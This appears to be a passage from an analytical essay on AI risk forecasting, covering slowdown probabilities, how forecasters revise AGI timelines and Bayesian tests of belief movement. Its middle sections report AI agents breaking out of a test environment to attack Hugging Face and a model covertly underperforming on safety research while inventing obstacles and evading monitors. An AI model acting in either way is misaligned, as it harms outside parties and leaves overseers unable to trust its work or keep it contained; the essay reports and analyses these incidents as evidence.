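A forecaster who has a probability for a slowdown can combine it with the chance of catastrophe in each case. This illustration uses the panel's 19% for slowing, Kokotajlo's 15% for catastrophe if people slow down, and an assumed 70% if they don't. The total is

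0.19 × 15% + 0.81 × 70% ≈ 60%

Doubling the chance of slowing to 38% brings the total down to 49%. The weights of the four combinations change as follows:

| | 19% chance of slowing | 38% chance of slowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race on, catastrophe | 57% | 43% |
| Race on, no catastrophe | 24% | 19% |
| Slow down, catastrophe | 3% | 6% |
| Slow down, no catastrophe | 16% | 32% |

The 11-point improvement depends on applying Kokotajlo's 15% chance of takeover to every slowdown, which is generous. He gave that figure for Plan A, in which governments hold back superintelligence for a decade, but the panel's 19% chance of a slowdown covers any delay of a year or more. Lifland's estimates for the shorter slowdowns of Plans B and C+ imply about a 50% chance of takeover. With 50% in place of 15%, the total chance of takeover starts at 66%, and doubling the chance of a slowdown lowers it only to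 62%. How long a slowdown lasts, and what people do with the time, may therefore matter more than whether one happens.

### Why the parts do not move separately

The calculation assumes that a forecaster can revise the chance of slowing and the two chances of catastrophe independently. In practice, a single piece of news or a new forecast of dates often changes all three.

If powerful AI arrives sooner, governments have less time to understand the situation and pass laws. But a faster pace is also more frightening, which could provoke a stronger response. Oscar expects the lack of time to matter more. The panelists who expected TED-AI soonest tended to think government action less likely, which supports his view, but eight people's opinions are weak evidence.

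Suppose Oscar is right, and the chance of a slowdown lasting a year or more is 8% if TED-AI is on course for 2027 and 30% if it is on course for later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a probability of 20% should put the overall chance of a slowdown at 26%. If evidence of faster progress raises the 20% to 50%, the chance of a slowdown falls to 19%. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 15% with a slowdown and 70% without one, the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 56% to 60%, although the forecaster has learned nothing about alignment. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, so it probably had a reason to move weight towards the race ending too.

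Ignoring this dependence also makes an early arrival look less likely than it is. Oscar's adjustment assumes that slowing is equally likely on every timeline. In the example, where the 2027 timeline has a 50% probability, a uniform 19% chance of slowing would leave about a 40% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. If the chance of slowing is only 8% on that timeline, the chance of TED-AI by then is 46%.

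If superintelligence arrives early, a catastrophe may also be more likely if nobody slows down. Harms recalls Kokotajlo saying on a podcast that he was much less worried about superintelligence if it came after 2030.

Warning signs create a different link. They should be commoner in worlds where AI really is dangerous, and they make people more willing to slow down. Oscar concludes that simply multiplying the probabilities, as above, gives too pessimistic an answer. An invented example with two equally likely kinds of world shows why:

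| | Dangerous world | Milder world | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of slowing | 30% | 8% | 19% |
| Catastrophe if people race on | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Catastrophe if people slow down | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The averages are the same as in the first calculation, which gave 60%. Calculating each world separately gives a 74% chance of catastrophe in the dangerous world and 42% in the milder one, or 58% overall. The total is lower because slowdowns happen more often where they reduce the risk most.

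The correction is only two points here, but the example also shows how easy it is to underestimate the risk after a slowdown. Catastrophe follows in 21% of all futures with a slowdown, not 15%, because most slowdowns happen in the dangerous world. Someone who hears that governments have slowed AI down should be less reassured than a 15% risk would warrant, because the news is also a sign that AI is dangerous. An official deciding whether to slow down needs to compare slowing with racing in the same world, and slowing helps a great deal in both worlds of the example.

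This assumes that people respond to warnings. Harms expects many warnings, but thinks they will be so ambiguous that the people in power learn to ignore them. If so, a slowdown would be about equally likely in either kind of world, and the simple multiplication would be roughly right.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thought the incident combined in one real event abilities that people had seen only separately.

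The break-in is evidence that AI is hard to control, and it fits Harms's prediction that a misaligned AI would not wait quietly in its datacentre. It is weaker evidence that AIs have the kind of goals that lead to the race ending. METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored, which is very different from wanting power over people. The agents also failed to stay hidden, whereas Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he worries most about failures that become obvious only when it is too late.

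The incident also made a slowdown more likely. By the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. He may have lowered his probability for Plan D partly because of the letter, not only the break-in, but he didn't separate the two in the interview. The newsletter *AI 185 preference cascade* reports that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar later introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in Congress.

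All this could raise or lower the total risk. Suppose the break-in leads a forecaster to raise the chance of catastrophe from 70% to 80% without a slowdown, and from 15% to 20% with one. If the chance of a slowdown stays at 19%, the total risk rises from 60% to 69%. If the political response raises the chance of a slowdown to 34%, the total is back at 60%. If the response is even stronger, the forecaster should conclude that the world has become safer, despite thinking that AI is more dangerous than before.

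By that measure, 34% looks high. An open letter and a bill require much less sacrifice than a slowdown, and in November Lifland and colleagues were still calling for a pause that nobody had started. The Swift Centre's forecasters gave only a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more, even though they knew about the summer's events. The break-in probably raised the chance of a short slowdown a good deal, but it probably raised the chance of a long one much less.

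### OpenAI's finding of covert underperformance

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI called it capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

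This resembles the evidence the committee faces in AI 2027, where the safety team suspects Agent-4 of sabotaging its research. But OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitoring. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. A model that quietly resists work it considers wrong is a different problem from one protecting a plan to take over, although both deceive the people who rely on them. OpenAI's finding is therefore more likely in a dangerous world than in a milder one, but perhaps not by much.

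The finding should also raise the estimated chance of catastrophe given a slowdown. A company that pauses to work on alignment would probably give much of that work to its AI. If the AI secretly does the work badly, the pause achieves less than its length suggests. The break-in at Hugging Face is weaker evidence for this, because it didn't involve safety research.

A report like this can also make a slowdown more likely because it gives officials and employees a concrete reason to distrust automated safety research. Its political effect is probably smaller than that of the break-in, which had an outside victim. The details are also ambiguous enough to fit Harms's prediction that leaders will learn to ignore such alarms. On balance, the report seems more likely to have raised the total risk than lowered it.

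OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which weakens the argument that dangerous worlds produce more warnings. If AIs become better at hiding what they do, the most dangerous worlds may produce fewer visible warnings than moderately dangerous ones. A forecaster who sees no incidents for a year would then have little reason to move weight away from the race ending.

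## Telling new information from a change of mood

News like the break-in at Hugging Face both informs and frightens people. A forecaster who raises a probability afterwards may be responding to the information or to the fright, and the published number looks the same either way. Readers have to know the reason for a revision to judge whether it is worth following.

### Reasons for changing a probability

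| Reason | Example | When it justifies a revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New data | METR publishes a new measurement | The result is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival |
| New analysis of old data | A forecaster notices that a familiar trend is steeper than they had assumed | The analysis is sound, and the forecaster counts it only once |
| A corrected error | Someone finds a mistake in a model | Always, by as much as the mistake had distorted the forecast |
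| A changed definition | A forecaster switches to an easier milestone | The number should change, although nobody has learned anything |
| Deference | A well-informed colleague expects an earlier date | The colleague knows something the forecaster doesn't, or reasons better |
| Vividness or fear | A forecaster reads a gripping story | Never by itself |

Changes of definition are easy to miss because people use the word "timelines" for several things. Mowshowitz's examples include the time until AI has particular abilities, until humans can no longer change course, and until everyone is dead. Someone who switches from one to another can publish a much earlier date without changing their mind.

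New analysis is harder to assess. People don't immediately see everything their evidence implies, so a forecaster who finds a flaw in an old argument is right to revise, even without new evidence. But there are always more arguments to examine, and a forecaster is more likely to look for reasons to expect AI soon when everyone else expects it soon. The forecast can then drift with the mood, even though each argument may be sound, because the forecaster never looked for arguments on the other side.

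Deference can also be a good reason to revise a forecast. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues against dismissing predictions of imminent superintelligence, partly because many well-informed people, some with impressive forecasting records, take them seriously. How much an opinion should count depends on how much more likely the person would be to hold it if it were true than if it were false. Someone who joined an AI company because they already expected superintelligence soon would probably say so either way, so their opinion is weak evidence.

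People who share an opinion may have got it from the same source. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2028 a 10% chance, and then five friends say they expect it. If the friends reached this view independently, and each was twice as likely to reach it if it is true as if it is false, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. If four of the friends took the view from the fifth, the odds should rise only to 2:9, or 18%. A forecaster who wrongly treats the friends as independent will become far too confident and add a sixth opinion for the next person to count, so a mood can spread even when nobody is frightened.

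Vividness affects estimates even when the facts stay the same. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's staff reported such large speedups partly because the survey asked for them as multiples. He would bet that people who might say AI made them 12 times as productive wouldn't say it made them 1,100% more productive, even though the two are equal.

Still, a strong impression sometimes comes from new information. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. He had tried new coding agents in between, so his reaction was based partly on new evidence. Someone who felt the same way after reading his post had learned much less.

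In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin cites Karpathy's reversal as part of a wider change of mood. He thinks the mood about AI has swung up and down since 2021, somewhat independently of technical progress. In October 2025 the public regarded OpenAI's GPT-5 as a flop, and people in the industry were discussing what AI agents lacked. But GPT-5 was on the existing trend, and since September 2024 the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising two to three times faster than before. Wiblin himself prepared a video explaining why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion had reversed by the time he published it.

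### The authors' own explanations

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, going back to 2018 and 2021, usually with a reason for each change. The list of forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project. The last column here shows which of the kinds described above each reason belongs to.

| Kokotajlo | Median | Stated reason or circumstance | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
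| 2018 | About 2070 | Estimated from his 30% for human-level AI by 2040 | Starting point |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Had raised the 30% to 40% | Not recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by then | Partly a changed definition |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None | Not recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Had joined OpenAI | New data, deference or mood |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's gaps argument, and events such as a slowdown in pretraining | New analysis and new data |
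| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Had talked to Ryan Greenblatt and broadly agreed with him | Deference or new analysis |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Events were moving somewhat slower than in AI 2027 | New data |

Kokotajlo's largest single change, about twenty years during 2020, has no recorded reason. The forecasts before and after it also concern different events, since a point of no return need not come at the same time as AGI. The December 2022 entry is ambiguous because at OpenAI he could see evidence that outsiders couldn't, but he was also surrounded by people who expected AGI soon, and the list doesn't separate these two influences.

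His explanation for February 2025 is the most informative. He said that the gaps argument had convinced him, but probably because recent events had already shaped his intuitions. An argument that had not persuaded him a year earlier might therefore have persuaded him then, largely because of the new data. A forecaster can easily count such data twice, once as evidence and once through the argument.

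| Lifland | Median | Stated reason | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2060 | Roughly agreed with a published estimate | Starting point |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks | New data |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten, but probably faster progress such as GPT-4, and perhaps Ajeya Cotra's revised forecast | New data, perhaps deference |
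| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten, but at least partly time spent around people with shorter timelines | Deference or mood |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of his timelines model, and higher RE-Bench scores than he would have guessed | New analysis and new data |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished models, with an allowance for their being wrong | New analysis |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down | Corrected error and new data |
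| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the AI Futures Model | New analysis |

Lifland moved his median by a total of 33 years, counting changes in both directions, and it ended 25 years earlier than it began. He has forgotten the exact reasons for two of the changes, which account for 15 of the 33 years. Counting years exaggerates the importance of the early changes, since moving from 2060 to 2050 affects near-term probabilities much less than moving from 2035 to 2025 would. But the forgotten reasons are from an important period, just before and during the writing of AI 2027.

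In 2021, Lifland assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards short timelines, or that the field attracted people who had them. By mid-2024, spending time with such people was moving his own median. GPT-4 had given him a reason to trust their judgement more, so this change could be reasonable. But he could also have got used to hearing their dates, and neither he nor anyone else can now tell which explanation is right.

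His reasons from December 2024 onwards are much easier to check because they refer to models and measurements. The July 2025 corrections came the month after titotal's critique of the timelines model. The AI Futures Project says in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of titotal's points also helped in developing the new model.

The revisions still followed the mood. Both men moved to later dates between April and November 2025, when opinion about AI was souring, and to earlier ones in April 2026, after it had recovered. If the mood responded to evidence, a forecaster who followed the evidence and one who followed the mood would both have revised this way. In 2025 Lifland could at least cite a corrected model and a measured slowdown, which are stronger evidence than his recollections of 2024.

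### Reactions to METR's report

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic offers a better test, because many people revised their forecasts within days of the same evidence. It was an estimate that AI progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

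Tadepalli calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". He thinks they respond readily to alarming news but little to reassuring news, and he mentions people who posted that METR's results made them feel physically ill. If he is right, forecasts will drift towards earlier dates even when the evidence is evenly balanced. His argument holds only if reassuring news of similar strength was available and forecasters gave it too little weight.

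Some reassuring news was available. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 20 November 2026) relayed MIT Technology Review's account of METR's latest tests. AI was still improving exponentially at tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

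The next day, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. He calculated that, at 80% reliability, the task length implied by AI 2027 was 111 times OpenAI's real figure and 114 times Google's. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's.

METR's result on evaluation design seems the more important of the two for the AI Futures Project's November forecast. The filtered model runs usually had AI with a median researcher's taste by September 2026. Such AI would presumably have produced at least one useful design, so the result counts against those runs if the models METR tested were close to Anthropic's best. Naam's comparison matters less because the forecast relied mainly on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, not on the length of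 task they could complete.

A forecaster can be right to respond more strongly to alarming news than to its absence. Suppose a forecaster gives fast AI progress a 20% chance. A striking result has a 16% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow, so its overall chance is 4%. If it appears, the forecaster should raise the probability of fast progress from 20% to 80%. If it doesn't, the forecaster should lower it only to 17.5%. The large rise and the small fall balance on average because the fall is 24 times as likely. A forecaster goes wrong by ignoring the small falls, which are easy to miss because a month without a striking result isn't news.

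AI 2027's authors both lengthened their timelines several times in 2025, which is some evidence against the charge in their case. Greenblatt also lengthened his that August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, even though progress had been faster than usual. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt judged the news by what he had expected, not by how impressive it sounded. He had thought that very fast progress was plausible, perhaps enough for AI to handle eight-hour tasks by then, and it hadn't happened.

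Accusations of overreaction can also be wrong. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked the use of an earlier METR result to justify short timelines. Its author has since added a note to the post that says, "It looks like I was wrong!"

### Whether people were catching up

Mowshowitz instead thinks that many people who reacted to METR's report were making revisions they should have made earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing internally, so he asks what anyone expected METR to find at Anthropic. His argument assumes that the earlier evidence was strong and public, and that people had seen it but given it too little weight. It implies that the size of the November revisions is a poor measure of the strength of METR's report.

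*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which appeared twelve days before the report, supports the first assumption. Todd found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and he himself had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. A forecaster who had kept track of those errors would have had a reason to revise their probabilities before November.

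Catching up with an overdue correction is legitimate, but it should be largely complete after one revision. If the same people keep "catching up" in the same direction after each frightening report, fear is a better explanation. Mowshowitz himself worries that some people have gone too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility.

A forecaster's answers to a few questions would help to separate the explanations:

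| Question | Responding to METR's report | Catching up | Following the mood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What evidence supports the new number? | Mainly METR's estimate | Mainly evidence from before November | Mainly other people's reactions |
| What if METR withdrew its estimate? | Most of the change should go | Most of the change should stay | It depends on how others react |
| Do the later reassuring results matter? | Yes, if they bear on research ability | Yes, for the same reason | Hardly at all |

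METR's estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues, whose August model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance. So they can't have been only catching up on earlier information, though they may have given too little weight in August to what the companies were saying. Sentinel's move of about three years fits every column of the table, as does almost any revision that a forecaster publishes as a date without an explanation.

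### Forecasts that change on reflection

Some forecasters say their probabilities would change if they thought for longer. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explains why, in early 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". In the week before he published, he had moved moderately towards longer timelines just by thinking about the question.

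Greenblatt still gives precise figures, even though he expects to change them, because he expects he would forecast slightly worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%. Similarly, a bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilogram gives a slightly better average if it shows decimals, although a single small change in its reading means little.

If a forecaster's answer to an unchanged question varies by five percentage points from week to week, a published revision of five points is weak evidence that the forecaster learned anything new, though a revision of fifteen points probably reflects new information. Forecasters could measure this variation by answering the same question twice, a week apart, with no important news in between. Without such a measurement, readers can't tell how much of a small revision is noise.

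Greenblatt's explanation has other strengths. He names the models that surprised him and says the first surprises alone would have been little reason to revise, since some models are bound to beat expectations. He changed his forecast after later models surprised him again. He had also predicted earlier, in writing, that AI would manage tasks about four times as long on easily checked software as on METR's tests. The real ratio seemed to be about twenty. In the same post he lists evidence against his revision, including AI's poor judgement, which he thinks is improving much more slowly than its other abilities.

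Tadepalli also changed his mind on reflection, though in the opposite direction from most people. He withdrew much of his early support for METR's findings, partly because of new evidence and partly because he thought through what a sevenfold speedup would imply.

The suspicion that forecasts follow the mood is older than these examples. In 2020 Cotra published a long forecast of when AI would transform the world, and in 2022 she brought her dates forward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI and later raised his estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a commenter suggests that social pressure may have made both of them choose cautious numbers at first, and notes that both later revised in the direction the "vibes" had moved. The commenter isn't sure that this is what happened, and suspects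 the motivated reasoning that most people engage in most of the time rather than dishonesty.

Cotra's own account partly fits the suspicion. She said her changes came largely from thinking about things more and talking about them. Thinking more can produce good new analysis, and conversation can pass on good arguments, but conversation also spreads a group's mood. Lifland thinks her view perhaps influenced his, in which case some of his revision may have come indirectly from the same conversations.

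Forecasts shifted along with the general mood, but that alone is weak evidence that forecasters were following it. AI was improving quickly throughout this period, which should have moved both honest forecasters and the mood towards earlier dates. A better test would be a period when the evidence and the mood moved in opposite directions. Wiblin's October 2025 example comes close, but Cotra and Carlsmith had revised their estimates years before.

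### Deciding in advance what would change a forecast

Forecasters can guard against mood by writing down, before a result arrives, how likely it is under each hypothesis. If they wait until afterwards, a striking result may seem almost inevitable if AI is advancing quickly and almost impossible otherwise, which makes its likelihood ratio look enormous.

The AI Futures Project's 4% is a partial example. It measures how unlikely the speedup was under the model, but not how much more likely METR would be to report it if AI will automate research in 2027 than if it won't. After the April 2026 update, a reader asked what would change the forecasts. One reply was that a very obviously accelerating time-horizon trend would lead to much shorter timelines, but it didn't specify how much shorter.

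Another remedy is to ask whether the opposite result would have moved the forecast as far. The two moves need not be equal, because an unexpected result should move a forecast further than an expected one. In the example above the rise was large and the fall small, but the fall can also be the larger of the two. Suppose someone gives fast progress a 50% chance, and thinks METR has a 95% chance of reporting a speedup at Anthropic if progress is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. A report of a speedup should then raise the forecast from 50% to 59%, while a report of no speedup should lower it to 12.5%.

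Anyone who agrees with Mowshowitz that METR's finding was predictable should have revised their forecast only a little in November, but should have been ready to revise it a lot if METR had found no speedup. Someone who says that neither result would have changed their forecast is not treating METR's work as evidence. Asking forecasters how they would respond to each possible result works best before the result comes out, because afterwards they can easily give whichever answer makes their revision look reasonable.

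Conditional forecasts serve the same purpose more formally. A forecaster gives the probability of a distant outcome both if some nearer event happens and if it doesn't. For instance, someone who gives a catastrophe a 12% chance might say 40% if AI automates most AI research by 2028 and 5% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent if the forecaster gives that automation a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. When 2028 comes, readers can compare the forecaster's actual revision with the one stated in advance.

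The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find nearer events worth asking about, using what it calls conditional trees. In a study published in 2024, it interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would change their views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. On average, the questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, meaning that the superforecasters expected the answers to change their forecasts more. The study couldn't show whether they would revise their forecasts as they had said, or whether doing so would make them more accurate. In 2025 the institute also ran a pilot with METR on the acceleration of AI research, the subject of METR's report a year later.

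Real events don't always match the wording of a condition. A forecaster who had written "if METR finds that AI has doubled the pace of AI research" would have had to decide whether METR's estimate met the condition, because AI accounted for only part of the acceleration in that estimate. Mood could influence that decision too. A condition leaves less room for this if it specifies a number, a date and who will judge whether it has been met.

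In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt describes abilities that AI should have if Anthropic is right, such as automating most white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously has none of those abilities by the start of July 2027, he will consider the prediction clearly false. This sets a date by which he must count their absence as evidence against the prediction, although "obviously" leaves room for argument if AI falls only slightly short.

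## How much a rational forecast should move over time

Readers can check whether a forecaster's changes to a probability are a reasonable size, even though they often can't tell why the forecaster made them. Someone who keeps swinging between 20% and 60% is probably making a mistake, even if each swing comes with a plausible reason.

### Today's probability is the average of later ones

A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Writers on rationality call this rule conservation of expected evidence, and a quantity that follows it is known in mathematics as a martingale.

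The rule follows from adding up the ways an event can happen. Suppose a forthcoming report will answer some question with yes or no. The event H can happen after either answer, so

P(H) = P(yes) × P(H given yes) + P(no) × P(H given no)

A forecaster who follows Bayes's rule will assign a hypothesis H the probability P(H given yes) if a report's answer is yes, and P(H given no) if it is no. Their current probability should equal the average of these two, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. The same is true for any number of possible answers and any number of reports. If their current probability differs from this average, they expect to revise it in a particular direction on average, and should make that revision now.

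Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies the rule to fears about AI. He imagines someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, so their probability of catastrophe now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If a rational forecaster has an 80% chance of revising a probability up by 8 points and a 20% chance of revising it down by 32 points, the next revision will probably be upwards, but the average change is zero. A run of revisions in one direction is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster is irrational.

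### Carlsmith's argument about AI risk

Carlsmith noticed that people became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But many of them, including Carlsmith, had expected AI to improve about that fast, so their earlier probabilities should already have allowed for it. He thinks they had accepted the prediction intellectually without feeling that it was real.

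His own mistake shows how a forecaster can find such an error without waiting for news. He originally gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These figures imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if people build it. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would justify. His 5% was therefore too low by his own standards, and he soon more than doubled it.

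The rule also limits how far a probability is likely to rise. If a forecaster at 5% thought there was a 60% chance of later reaching 10%, those futures alone would contribute 6% to the average, which is more than 5%. In general, the chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold can't exceed 1/x. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever raising it to 1%. The same limit applies to pessimists, so anyone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

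The rule applies to the probabilities a forecaster would reach by reasoning well, not to whatever they will happen to feel, since future fear may be a bad guide. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith accepts this, but on AI he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more evidence. If the fright in November 2026 was partly a mood, forecasters didn't need to anticipate that part.

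Predictable increases can also be rational when the reassuring evidence comes late. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so after one mile. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%, though they will still probably survive. People who expect powerful AI soon, but think it will probably be safe, may likewise become more worried as it approaches. The increase should be small, though, and someone who jumps from 8% to 50% on seeing no sign has made a mistake somewhere.

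A commenter on the essay mentions research by Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on interest rates, where market forecasts seem to move predictably. A rational forecaster needs time to distinguish a slow, lasting change from a temporary blip, and may revise several times in the same direction. These revisions look predictable afterwards, but the forecaster couldn't know at the time that the change would last. This could explain some of the long movement towards earlier AI dates.

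Repeated swings are harder to justify. Another commenter calculates that a forecaster at 20% should assign at most a 2/3 chance to reaching 30%, and from there at most a 7/8 chance to returning to 20%. The probability of ten such round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about 0.5%. Carlsmith admits that his worry fluctuates from day to day. One explanation he considers, also from Grace, is that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once.

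Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old number. A forecaster whose estimate was far too low should correct it fully, even if the correction is larger than the old estimate allowed.

### Belief movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the martingale property into a statistical test that doesn't require knowing the evidence. The test compares belief movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a stated probability over time, with the reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, which is p(1 − p) at the start minus p(1 − p) at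 the end.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision from p to q,

movement − reduction = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and the possible values of q average to p, so the right-hand side averages zero. Its sum over a whole series of revisions therefore also averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and gives the probability that both will be heads:

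| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, because no uncertainty remains at the end. The person reasons perfectly in all four rows, but the movement in each row differs from the average.

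Too much movement means a forecaster tends to drift back towards 50% after moving away from it. Overreacting to new evidence and forgetting old evidence both cause this. Underreacting to new evidence causes too little movement, as does a strong enough bias towards a first impression.

Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on three sets of data. The first contained 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 volunteers, who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors could produce this excess only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a forecaster at 50%. Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, it had a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of a year.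 The volunteers were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, so professional forecasters might do better.

The second set came from a website's algorithm for predicting baseball games, whose forecasts moved about 7% too little. The third came from Betfair, a betting exchange, where odds during sports matches moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% excluding very small trades. Individual errors may partly cancel out when many people bet against each other.

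*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they probably revise too much after routine benchmark results and too little after a rare, highly informative report.

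### The probability of AGI by the end of 2027

To apply the test to AI 2027's authors, readers need the probability each author gave to one fixed event at the time of each forecast. The natural event is AGI, or TED-AI, by the end of 2027. The authors' updates mostly give median dates, which only put bounds on that probability. For example, when Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025, his probability went from at least 50% to at most 50%.

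The probabilities in the last column of this table are invented, but they fit his published figures. They start at 40% and put him at the top of the authors' range in November 2026 because his dates have usually been the earliest.

| Vintage | Published figure | Limit on AGI by the end of 2027 | Illustrative probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Median 2028 | At most 50% | 40% |
| August 2025 | Median end of 2029 | Below 50% | 30% |
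| January 2026 | Median December 2030 | Below 50% | 20% |
| April 2026 | Median about mid-2029 | Below 50% | 25% |
| August 2026 | 50% for SAR, an earlier milestone, before 2029 | At most 50% | 30% |
| November 2026 | 35–65% across the authors | 35–65% | 65% |

The squared changes are 0.01, 0.01, 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.1225, which add up to a movement of 0.1475. Uncertainty fell only from 0.24 to 0.2275, a reduction of 0.0125. Movement was almost twelve times the reduction in uncertainty. If Kokotajlo's probability in November was instead 35%, movement was 0.0275, about twice the reduction.

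Nearly all of the excess comes from the last revision. Up to August 2026, the illustrative movement is 0.025, close to the reduction of 0.03. The earlier revisions, first towards later dates and then towards earlier ones, look ordinary by this measure.

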